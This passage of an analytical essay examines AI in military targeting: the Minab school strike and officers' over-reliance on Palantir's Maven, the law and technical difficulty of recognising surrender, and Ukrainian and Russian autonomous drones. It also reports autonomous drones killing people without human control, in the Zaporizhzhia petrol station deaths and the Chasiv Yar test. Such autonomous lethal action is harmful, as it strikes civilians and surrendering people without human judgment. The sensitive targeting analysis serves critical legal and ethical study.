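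Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. This could be true of software set up to search current images and public listings. But the attack used software that already combined more than 150 sources of data, and the school remained on the list.

In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that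 people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

The accounts from March and September are compatible. Albergotti's sources explain where the wrong label came from, and people had clearly left it in place. Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody removed it in time. Software could have contributed to that, since officers who believe a program looks for outdated data have less reason to look themselves. These officers seem to have trusted a check their software did not perform, unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a label their computer had produced.

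Maven may also have contributed by speeding up the work. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and with Maven much of that work took minutes. The Trump administration set the pace by demanding an overwhelming assault. However, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets, and Central Command might not have been able to prepare so many without it. Planners working by hand from the same database could still have chosen the school, since they would have had the same label and the same interest in the Guard's navy. But they would probably have handled fewer targets, or started earlier and had more time for each.

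Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's and spoke six months later, so their account deserves more weight. However, military officials may prefer to blame the product, and its maker may prefer to blame the data. If the Pentagon released records of which files the reviewers opened and for how long, those records would settle part of the question.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was making civilian protection a focus of its sales pitch. The new functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove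 that the old software was defective, since nobody has shown that Palantir had promised one. If officers now assume that Maven catches every outdated record, they will be relying on it much as they did before.

### Crootof's case against the institution

Crootof argues that the main fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it uses AI. She cites the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike in Kabul. In both, operators took ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was lawful. AI can repeat such mistakes faster and more often, and a person in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard because people defer to machines and misread their displays.

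Crootof calls the school strike preventable because the Pentagon had already studied how to prevent these errors. A review of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, so better identification need not make missions less successful. In her view, the Pentagon under Hegseth gave up this work. She does not think contractors can replace it, because they profit from selling their products and have legal protection if those products fail.

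One objection is that blaming the institution may let a badly designed product escape scrutiny. If Maven's displays or training materials led officers to believe that Maven checked for old data, Palantir would share responsibility. Crootof's argument allows for this, since she counts poor interface design among the failures of a targeting process, but the title of her essay is too simple to cover it.

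Crootof also identifies a gap in the law. People are criminally liable for wartime acts only if they acted wilfully, and a state is responsible only if it committed an internationally wrongful act, so the victims of a true accident have no remedy. She proposes new mechanisms to compensate them, which would also give governments a reason to prevent accidents. According to WBOI, the journalist Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News said in October that the United States had announced nothing about compensation for Minab.

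The Minab strike may not fall into that gap. According to the Los Angeles Times, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the building was a lawful target, as the duty of precaution requires. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment. The strike is harder to call an accident if commanders knowingly bypassed warnings, as CNN's sources say, than if the only warning was a note none of them had seen.

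### The unpublished investigation

In his first public comment, on 4 March, Hegseth said the Pentagon was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Three days later President Trump blamed Iran. In July Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

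Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it. Another CNN source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

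The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The command then let only a handful of officers see them, although interviews with those involved in the strike might have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. As with the analyst's 2019 note, people choosing targets could not see information that might have changed their decisions. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study.

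Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had "no updates to announce at this time".

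A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release, but in mid-November Congress had not agreed on a final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently not released the report.

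## Recognising surrender

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the rule of distinction, often described as a protection for civilians, also covers combatants who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. A soldier can gain protection from attack in the few seconds it takes to drop his rifle and raise his hands. No database can record that change in advance, so the crew or the software controlling the weapon has to detect it on the spot. The building in Minab, by contrast, had been a school for years before the missiles hit it, so planners had time to find the mistake.

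### Whom Article 41 protects

Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a combatant is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. In each case he must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. The ban covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat.

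The Protocol does not list the gestures that count as a clear expression of surrender. The ICRC gives raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag as examples, and allows for "any other suitable fashion". Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, say the person surrendering is responsible for making it clear. They cite a European Court of Human Rights ruling on a Hungarian insurgent who hid a pistol in his coat in 1956 and drew it while arguing with officers. The court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, and held that a surrendering fighter must at least raise his hands. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol notes that a soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms while still carrying a weapon. The presence or absence of a visible weapon is therefore not enough to establish whether someone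 is surrendering.

A white flag traditionally signals a request for talks, and some states expressly reject the idea that it means surrender. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender under a white flag and were killed by enemy fire. The incident is disputed, but one group of Argentines was apparently surrendering while another was not. Software that correctly detected the flag would still have had to determine which soldiers it applied to.

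Protection ends when the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Hostile acts include shooting, radioing his own side and destroying codes or equipment. Lesser resistance does not end protection. According to Jasutis and colleagues, soldiers may use the force they need to restrain an unarmed prisoner who struggles while they tie his hands, but they may not attack him. A robot armed only with a machine gun could not restrain him, so it would have to hold fire and let him struggle.

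Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must also be able to accept a surrender for it to be valid. The US Law of War Manual requires this. Suppose the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft's pilots cannot land to take the crew prisoner, so on the American view the offer to surrender does not protect the crew. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition, and that protection starts when the intention to surrender is clear. If the attacker must be able to take prisoners, people might never be able to surrender validly to a drone far from friendly troops.

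In Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach law to American officers, argue that whether a soldier can surrender to a drone depends on the circumstances. They think a drone operator who can see the soldier, answer him and lead him away has enough control to accept his surrender, even if the drone is unarmed. During the Iraq war, Apache helicopter pilots reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the pilots killed both men. The pilots had recognised the surrender, and the fault lay in the rule applied afterwards, so a better detector would not have saved the men.

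### From a gesture to a held shot

To respect a surrender, a targeting system has to detect the act, infer the intention behind it, distinguish genuine surrender from deception, detect any change in intention, and stop the attack in time. Detecting raised hands is only part of the first step.

Whether software can detect raised arms depends on the camera's resolution, distance and angle. Suppose a drone's camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view. At 300 metres each pixel covers about 18 centimetres, so a standing man seen from the side is 10 pixels tall and his forearm is less than a pixel wide. At 50 metres he is 60 pixels tall, and the software has a fair chance of detecting his arms. A zoom lens would help at longer range but would show less of his surroundings. From directly overhead, raised arms point at the camera and nearly disappear.

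Intention is harder to recognise because the same movement can have several meanings. A man who raises his arms may be surrendering, waving to a comrade or climbing out of a trench. Jasutis and colleagues give the case of 40 soldiers who lay down their weapons and walk towards an enemy trench. At 50 metres, 20 of them start to run. They may be attacking, or they may be fleeing fire from their own side, which sometimes shoots at men who surrender. It helps to know whether anyone had told them to walk slowly, but a system cannot learn this from a camera.

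Fighters sometimes feign surrender in order to attack, although the law of war forbids this as perfidy. In 2003, Iraqis who had pretended to surrender opened fire on US Marines in at least two ambushes. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. Until the moment of attack, a false surrender can look exactly like a real one. The fighters in Mosul gave soldiers one further clue when they refused an order to come forward in small groups.

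The system must also keep track of who has surrendered. If two men go behind a wall and one comes out with his hands up, software that has lost track of them may assign his protected status to the other man, or treat him as a new target when he lowers his arms to walk.

Finally, the weapon has to be able to break off an attack. The man's arms become easy to see at 50 metres, a distance that a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 1.8 seconds. In that time, the software has to recognise the gesture and turn the drone away. A bomb cannot turn away once the drone has released it.

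Errors at each step add up. If a system got each of the five steps right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would handle about 77% of real surrenders correctly. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a poor image would probably cause several errors at once.

### Why training examples are scarce and varied

Drone video shows soldiers surrendering much less often than walking, hiding or fighting. Surrender also takes many forms. Tank crews turn the gun away, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and its crew come on deck. Infantry may shout, hold up a sign, take off their equipment or lie face down.

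Armies could stage surrenders to produce training footage, but actors who know they are safe will probably make full, steady gestures in good light. A frightened man with an injured shoulder may raise one arm for a second in smoke. Footage from real battles has a different bias, because units have good reason to publish surrenders that ended well and little reason to publish those in which they killed the person surrendering. Developers are therefore least likely to receive the examples they most need for training.

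A model also cannot learn some labels from images alone. If a false surrender looks the same as a real one until the last moment, identical frames will have different correct labels. A model trained on more frames would learn how often surrenders in the training data were false, but that rate may differ from one enemy unit to the next.

The published arguments about surrender recognition rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Neither the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, nor Jasutis and colleagues cite a test of how often software recognises a surrender. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, an advocacy paper by Nardacci (2026), proposes criteria for deciding whether armed forces could build the capability. The criteria include labelled examples from realistic settings, a response time short enough for the weapon, and independent checks of recall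 (the share of real surrenders that the software finds) and precision (the share of its "surrender" labels that are right). Recall matters more to the person surrendering, because software with perfect precision could still miss half of all surrenders.

### Fighters who cannot signal

Article 41 protects unconscious people even though they cannot signal surrender. The Case Matrix Network, a resource on international criminal law, quotes the lawyer Michael Cottier's view that attackers need no particular signal when a person is obviously hors de combat. A system built only to look for surrender signals would therefore fail to recognise these people as protected.

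Recognising people who are too badly hurt to fight may be harder than recognising raised hands. A sniper can lie as still as an unconscious man. A soldier with a bandaged leg who can still fire a rifle remains a lawful target, while one with no visible injury may be too badly concussed to defend himself. A single picture often shows only that a person is on the ground, not whether he can still fight.

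How long a person has been motionless is some evidence of whether he can still fight. If a man has not moved in the ten minutes since an explosion beside him, he is probably dead or incapacitated, and little military advantage is lost by holding fire. A weapon that classifies each frame separately would not use this evidence. It might even rank him higher as a target, because a motionless body is easy to track.

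### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow wrote about ethics and left the law to lawyers. He argued that distinguishing military from civilian objects would not be enough, because it does not reveal what a soldier is doing. He granted that autonomous weapons might make this distinction reliably in some settings. For example, software might identify a soldier as any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm.

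On his account, a surrendering soldier intends three things: to stop fighting and place himself under enemy control, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. Under the right conditions, the gesture of surrender itself changes his status, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. A machine would therefore have to interpret people's intentions, which humans do with abilities that evolved over millions of years. It would also have to tell sincere intentions from feigned ones.

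In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not recognise objects in real time, from a moving machine and across many environments. That claim is now partly outdated, because drones in Ukraine routinely recognise targets, though with many errors. Better computer vision is less likely to weaken his argument about intention, because an image may not contain the evidence that separates a real surrender from a false one.

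Human soldiers miss surrenders too, so Sparrow asks how reliable a machine must be and gives three possible standards. It might have to do as well as soldiers actually do in war, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. If soldiers missed 10% of surrenders in practice and would miss 3% with every reasonable effort, a machine that missed 5% would meet only the lowest standard. Someone who judges weapons by the total harm they cause should accept that machine, since it would replace soldiers who do worse, but someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right to a proper effort should not. Sparrow does not choose between them, but he expected machines to take some time to reach even the lowest standard.

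He then considers ways around the problem. An army could restrict autonomous weapons to attacking other unmanned machines, but this would leave them little military use. It could let them attack only troops who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered, but the enemy would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon came near. This limit looks better when wounded fighters are also considered, because it protects an unconscious man without anyone having to diagnose him. Weapons that aim at equipment, or use rubber bullets or gas, would reduce the danger but still kill some people.

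Sparrow thinks the most promising restriction is to limit these systems to particular kinds of warfare. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in flight, and a submarine that surrenders may well surface first. The American CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at submerged submarines, was therefore very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered. He also finds that operator approval and electronic surrender beacons help only in part.

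Sparrow thinks the ethics of using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender depend largely on what happens between launch and impact. A weapon on a "tight leash" is fast or fired at short range, and chooses among a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check for surrender before launch. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a torpedo, which may run for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime.

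A weapon on a "long leash" may travel or wait for a long time and attack targets that nobody had singled out. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine sent to attack all military ships in a wide area. One defence of such weapons is that the person who launches them accepts a small, calculated risk of hitting someone who has surrendered. Sparrow objects that a calculation made before launch may not satisfy a duty owed to the particular person attacked, because no human has checked whether that person has surrendered. Sparrow also objects that launching such a weapon may come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids, since the commander knows that some people will have no effective way to surrender. This second objection is strong only if the law requires armies to safeguard the chance to surrender as well as forbidding them to deny it on purpose.

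Suppose 0.5% of enemy units surrender each hour, and soldiers take them away three hours later. If a commander checks a target at launch and the weapon hits it ten minutes later, the chance that it has surrendered is about 0.08%. If the weapon hits after three hours, the chance is about 1.5%. Longer delays don't raise it further, because captors are then removing units as fast as others surrender. But a long-leash weapon may also attack many targets. If a group of such weapons attacks 100 units, each with a 1.5% chance of having surrendered, the chance of hitting at least one that has surrendered is 78%.

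Sparrow argues that the number of possible targets also complicates responsibility. If launching the weapon counts as attacking everything it might hit, the person who launches it is responsible for attacks on people they never saw. If the machine makes the attack, that person may escape blame, but then nobody may be responsible. Sparrow is undecided about long-leash weapons. He thinks a low enough risk might make them acceptable, but he still finds it wrong to launch something that could kill people months later whether or not they have surrendered.

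### Torpedoes, mines and machines that watch

The torpedo comparison works because, in Sparrow's example, nobody can act on the surrender after launch. But if a drone can turn away and sends video of its target to an operator who can call off the attack, that operator is in much the same position as a soldier aiming a rifle. Article 41 applies if the operator should recognise the surrender on the screen, however long ago the drone was launched.

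It is less clear what follows if no person sees the video. The weapon then has an image of a man with his hands up, but nobody has recognised that he is surrendering. Jasutis and colleagues say that a commander may have to use readily available equipment, such as night-vision goggles or good binoculars, to check for surrender before attacking. A camera already pointed at the target seems at least as readily available. But it helps only if software can interpret the image, and the law does not require what is not feasible. If no such software exists, the commander has to decide whether to release the weapon among infantry at all.

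A duty that depended entirely on the camera would also let manufacturers avoid it by leaving the camera out. Sparrow's criterion does not have this weakness, because a weapon that roams for hours is on a long leash even if it has no camera.

The comparison with mines is more favourable to autonomous weapons, but it is weaker. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, but anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain lawful, so defenders of long-leash weapons can fairly point out that the law permits some weapons that cannot recognise surrender. A mine, however, stays in place until something sets it off, so a soldier who stops and raises his hands will rarely detonate one. The same soldier is an easier target for a drone that is searching for him, because he is standing still in the open.

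### Surrenders to Ukrainian drones and robots

Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned aircraft since at least 1991, when several Iraqis on Faylaka Island signalled to an American Pioneer drone that was inspecting bomb damage. Coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner. In 2022 Ukraine introduced a procedure for surrendering to drones, called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, receives a meeting place and waits there for a small drone. When it arrives, he looks at it and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to accept the surrender, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian lines while the soldier follows.

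The programme's figures do not show how often this works. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries by February 2023, according to Articles of War, while Jasutis and colleagues cite a little over 4,000 requests to surrender by early January. By then, the ministry's video had confirmed at least one surrender to a drone.

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that drones had captured a Russian position in Kharkiv region. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, a small aerial drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines struck the entrance to a dugout. Operators had orders to strike again and were sending in a second robot when two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender". The Ukrainians withheld the second strike, and one of them flew a small Mavic quadcopter down to the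 soldiers, who followed it and then lay on the ground. Infantry then secured the position.

People controlled these machines. The brigade's operators narrate the video and describe the order, the sign and the decision to send the Mavic. In Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't*, the analyst John Hardie says ground robots need constant attention because they cannot yet navigate reliably on their own. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes such robots as mostly remote-controlled, with autonomy for particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

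The brigade called this the first time in modern warfare that unmanned systems alone had captured enemy positions and taken prisoners. Soldiers had surrendered to drones before, including Iraqis in 1991 and a Russian filmed in 2022. The narrower claim that unmanned machines did all the fighting to take a fortified position may be true, but it comes from the brigade itself. An operator said that "not a single shot was fired", which is accurate only if explosions are not counted as shots.

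In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot armed with a machine gun. The account comes from a video by the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, which shows the men approaching one at a time, taking off their gear and lying down beside the robot. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous and the capture the first of its kind, but later says that the robot operates "under remote supervision". The robot's AI detects, locks onto and tracks targets, and the article mentions no function for recognising surrender. The soldiers reportedly followed commands, but the article does not explain who gave them or who decided not to shoot.

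This case has therefore not been shown to be the first surrender to an autonomous robot. It was not the first surrender to a ground robot either, because the Russians in July 2025 had already surrendered to one. Both events show that a person can recognise surrender through a camera and that soldiers will surrender to a machine if they expect someone to be watching. Neither is evidence that software can recognise surrender. If the second robot at the dugout had been carrying out its order alone, it would have had to notice the cardboard sign, read handwritten Russian and cancel the attack.

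### Agreed signals, beacons and broadcasts

An agreed gesture, such as facing the drone with both hands raised, would give software a narrower pattern to detect, and soldiers would need no radio link to use it. But an enemy can easily copy the gesture, and conscripts or militia members may never have heard of it. They might surrender in another way that any human would understand. Article 41 still protects them if they clearly express an intention to surrender, so an agreed gesture can supplement other surrender signals but cannot replace them.

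Sparrow considers an electronic beacon that transmits an internationally agreed surrender signal. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one, and software would not have to interpret gestures. He thinks it is a stretch to imagine every infantry soldier carrying such a device, and wildly implausible that insurgents would. Beacons also solve the problem of recognising surrender only if everyone without an active one remains a legitimate target. A soldier whose beacon was broken or buried under rubble could then not surrender to the machine.

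The RAF Tornado shot down in 2003 shows how dangerous that rule could be. Patriot's computer treated the lack of a transponder reply as evidence of an enemy missile, but the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power. Jamming could also block a beacon's signal, and troops could switch their beacons on when a weapon approached and off again once it had gone. A targeting system should therefore treat a beacon's signal as a reason to hold fire, but infer nothing from the lack of one.

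Ukraine has also used drones with loudspeakers that play recorded messages in Russian and Ukrainian, inviting soldiers to put down their weapons. Spoken instructions help people who do not know an agreed signal, provided they can hear and understand them. They also make deception harder. A man who puts down his rifle, walks ten steps and lies on his face when told to has given much better evidence of his intention than a man who only raises his hands, though he could still be hiding a grenade. A drone can play a recording without a radio link, but if the link has failed, the software has to judge the response. The software should not treat someone who fails to respond as hostile, since an explosion may have deafened him.

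Broadcasts take time and reveal the drone's presence. Sparrow notes that armies have generally not accepted a duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking. They would therefore probably use broadcasts only where they want prisoners or can wait.

### Referral to an operator and refusal to fire

An operator who approves each attack can use knowledge that the software lacks, including what earlier prisoners did and what instructions the soldiers received. Human approval is the best proposed answer to false surrender and unfamiliar signals, because a person can understand a cardboard sign without having seen one in training. The operator still needs a clear picture and enough time to decide.

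Sparrow warns against asking an operator only about doubtful cases. Suppose 100 soldiers surrender, and the software refers 90 of them to the operator but confidently labels the other 10 as fighters. The operator never sees those 10. Requiring the operator to approve every attack would bring those 10 to the operator's attention, but by the US definition the weapon would then no longer be autonomous. This requirement also fails if jamming cuts the link between the weapon and the operator, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

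Systems that only recommend targets have a related problem. Nardacci imagines a surveillance drone whose software labels a man with raised hands "still present in threat zone", and an operator who relies on the label and approves the attack. Nardacci proposes that software flag possible surrender as a separate state. This seems sensible even if the flag is often wrong, because it gives the operator a reason to look again. But a missing flag could mislead operators who come to assume that the software finds every surrender.

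Nardacci also argues that machines may act too fast for people to intervene, so the only safeguard quick enough could be the weapon's own ability to recognise surrender. This argument is strongest for missile defence, where nobody is likely to surrender. A drone hunting infantry can often circle for another ten seconds while an operator looks. Even where only built-in recognition would be fast enough, it may not be reliable.

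If no operator can answer, the weapon could be programmed not to fire whenever its software is uncertain. This works without a radio link and may help people who signal surrender in unfamiliar ways, but only if the software can detect its own uncertainty. A model that can choose only between "fighting" and "surrendering" may give a man holding a sign the wrong label with high confidence, so engineers would need a separate method of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

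Refusing to attack also has a military disadvantage, because the weapon will spare some soldiers who are still fighting. How many it spares depends on where engineers set the threshold. Suppose weapons observe 10,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 100 are surrendering. If the software recognises 95% of surrenders and mistakes 2% of the other soldiers for surrendering ones, it would attack 5 surrendering soldiers and spare 198 who are still fighting. At a more cautious setting, with rates of 99% and 10%, it would attack 1 and spare 990. Many people would accept sparing more fighters to avoid killing soldiers who are surrendering, since the weapon can often attack a fighter later but a killing is irreversible.

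The enemy can change these numbers, though. Once soldiers learn that raised hands stop the weapon, many more may raise their hands and pick up their rifles after it leaves. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrendered to a machine could lawfully rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to take them prisoner. An army that sees this happen may stop believing anyone who surrenders to a machine. Something similar happened in Sri Lanka, where the army chief said in 2001 that the Tamil Tigers often used surrender as a ruse, and few soldiers were willing to risk taking prisoners. Those soldiers each decided for themselves whether to shoot, but a commander could make the same change across a whole fleet of autonomous weapons by lowering one threshold.

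## Civilians near a target, and limits on place and time

Software that correctly recognises every tank and every surrender can still carry out an unlawful attack, because a label describes the target and not the people around it. The First Additional Protocol forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A rocket launcher in an empty field should get the same label as one beside a full clinic, but a commander might lawfully attack only the first. The people in charge must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

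### People the camera or the model leaves out

Suppose a drone's camera points straight down with a 60° field of view. From 100 metres up it covers ground about 115 metres across, and from 20 metres only about 23. If the warhead can injure people 50 metres from the target, then below about 87 metres the camera no longer covers the whole area in danger. As the drone dives, its view of the target improves while people further out disappear from the image. Software could keep a record of the people the camera captured from higher up, but that record would leave out anyone under a roof or inside a vehicle.

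Other civilians are in plain view, but the model has no category for them. This may have happened when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of several Molniya drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, where software chose the final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. One drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii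 Svirin and Roman Karpii.

On this account, the software did not mistake the three people for propane tanks. If the drone had hit a tank, the explosion might well have killed more people. A model trained only to find tanks has no output for a student standing beside one, so it cannot signal the drone to turn away.

The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three Ukrainians does not appear in the newspaper's article. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. A person had still apparently chosen to send the drone to a petrol station, which endangered civilians however well the software worked.

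### The test near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have used a less selective design two years earlier. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that a military unit had tested ten quadcopters that attacked without human control. The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two heavily contested towns in eastern Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around the middle of 2024.

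HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* gives the fullest description of the flight. The drones flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody could watch their video or call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

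Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. Kyiv has not confirmed that the test took place, and 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has published video or other proof. No recording of the attacks exists, so those involved inferred from the later inspection that the drones had killed the soldiers. The unit carried out the test during a Ukrainian counterattack, so artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers instead.

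Even if the inference is right, the result is weak evidence of how well the drones chose their targets. If each drone hit a different target, two soldiers and a truck account for three of the ten drones, and the published accounts do not explain what happened to the rest. A later inspection could also miss a wounded person who had crawled away. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування*, drawing on a report by Ars Technica, adds that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots, and that such a mission risks hitting friendly troops or civilians.

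Kokhanovskyy, whom UNIAN identifies as the head of the drone company Aero Center, says the design never went into wider use. One academic cited by Tom's Hardware concluded that the test must have shown keeping people in control works better. That is possible, but Ukraine's rules could also explain why the test was not repeated.

### Ukraine's rule on the final attack

According to people at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, the Ukrainian government prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, this would rule out the machine vision that Ukrainian drones already use on a large scale to stay locked onto an operator's chosen target for the last stretch of flight. 24 Kanal describes the rule more narrowly, as a ban on letting AI make the final decision to strike, which fits this practice better.

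Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment, told reporters that his unit uses no drones that select and strike targets without an operator. Soldiers said the same in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), which describes drones that find and follow targets on their own. These statements are about current practice, so they are consistent with one test having taken place in 2024.

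Kokhanovskyy said that officials were discussing with arms companies whether to relax the rule. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The government may exempt trials from the rule, or the rule may allow more than its short public descriptions suggest. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new international protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї*.

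### An assumption in place of recognition

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the software near Chasiv Yar needed to detect people and vehicles but not to tell soldiers from civilians. Whoever planned the mission had already assumed that everyone in the area was an enemy, so the drones treated each person they found as one.

Testing how well a detector finds people does not reveal whether it is wrong to assume that everyone in an area is an enemy. Suppose an area contains 49 enemy soldiers and one resident who stayed behind to look after her animals. A detector that finds every person scores 100% on the test, and the system then attacks all 50. A detector that finds only half of them has an even chance of missing the resident. Improving the detector therefore puts her in more danger, because the system treats everyone it finds there as an enemy.

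The assumption that everyone in an area is a lawful target can still be a good one. If troops have watched a trench for weeks and seen only enemy soldiers, a person's presence there may identify them more reliably than a model classifying muddy figures from above. The assumption is weaker during a counterattack, when the attacker's own infantry may enter the area the drones are searching. It also fails for military medics, whom the law protects even though they belong to the enemy's forces.

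### The chance that an empty area stays empty

Suppose that an area contains no civilians when the last person checks it, and that civilians then enter at random, once an hour on average. Each minute has roughly a 1 in 60 chance of an entry. The chance that nobody enters for ten minutes is therefore 59/60 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance of at least one entry. Dividing the time into ever smaller slices gives the exact formula, in which r is the average number of entries per hour and t is the time in hours:

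P(at least one entry) = 1 − e^(−rt)

| Time since the last check | Chance of at least one entry |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 3 hours | 95% |

The figure for an hour is 63%, not 100%, because some hours have several entries and others have none. One entry an hour is an illustration, not an estimate for Chasiv Yar. At that rate, if drones flew for ten minutes after the last check, there would be a 15% chance that a civilian entered the area before they started searching. Ten minutes of searching would raise that chance to 28%. The chance of a civilian death is lower, because some of those who enter would leave and the drones might not find the others.

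People are more likely to enter a larger area. Doubling the sides of a one-kilometre square doubles its boundary from four kilometres to eight. If people cross each kilometre of boundary equally often, the larger square has two entries an hour instead of one, and the chance of at least one entry in ten minutes rises from 15% to 28%. A larger area is also harder to check before launch.

The formula assumes that the area starts empty, that the average rate stays constant and that one entry does not make another more likely. The first assumption can be wrong even after an evacuation, because people who are old, ill or unwilling to leave may remain. Suppose that after an evacuation one civilian enters every ten hours on average, and there is a 20% chance that someone stayed behind unseen. The chance of a civilian being in the area at some point is then 21% for a ten-minute mission and 28% for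 an hour. Shortening the mission reduces the risk only a little, because most of it comes from the chance that someone stayed behind.

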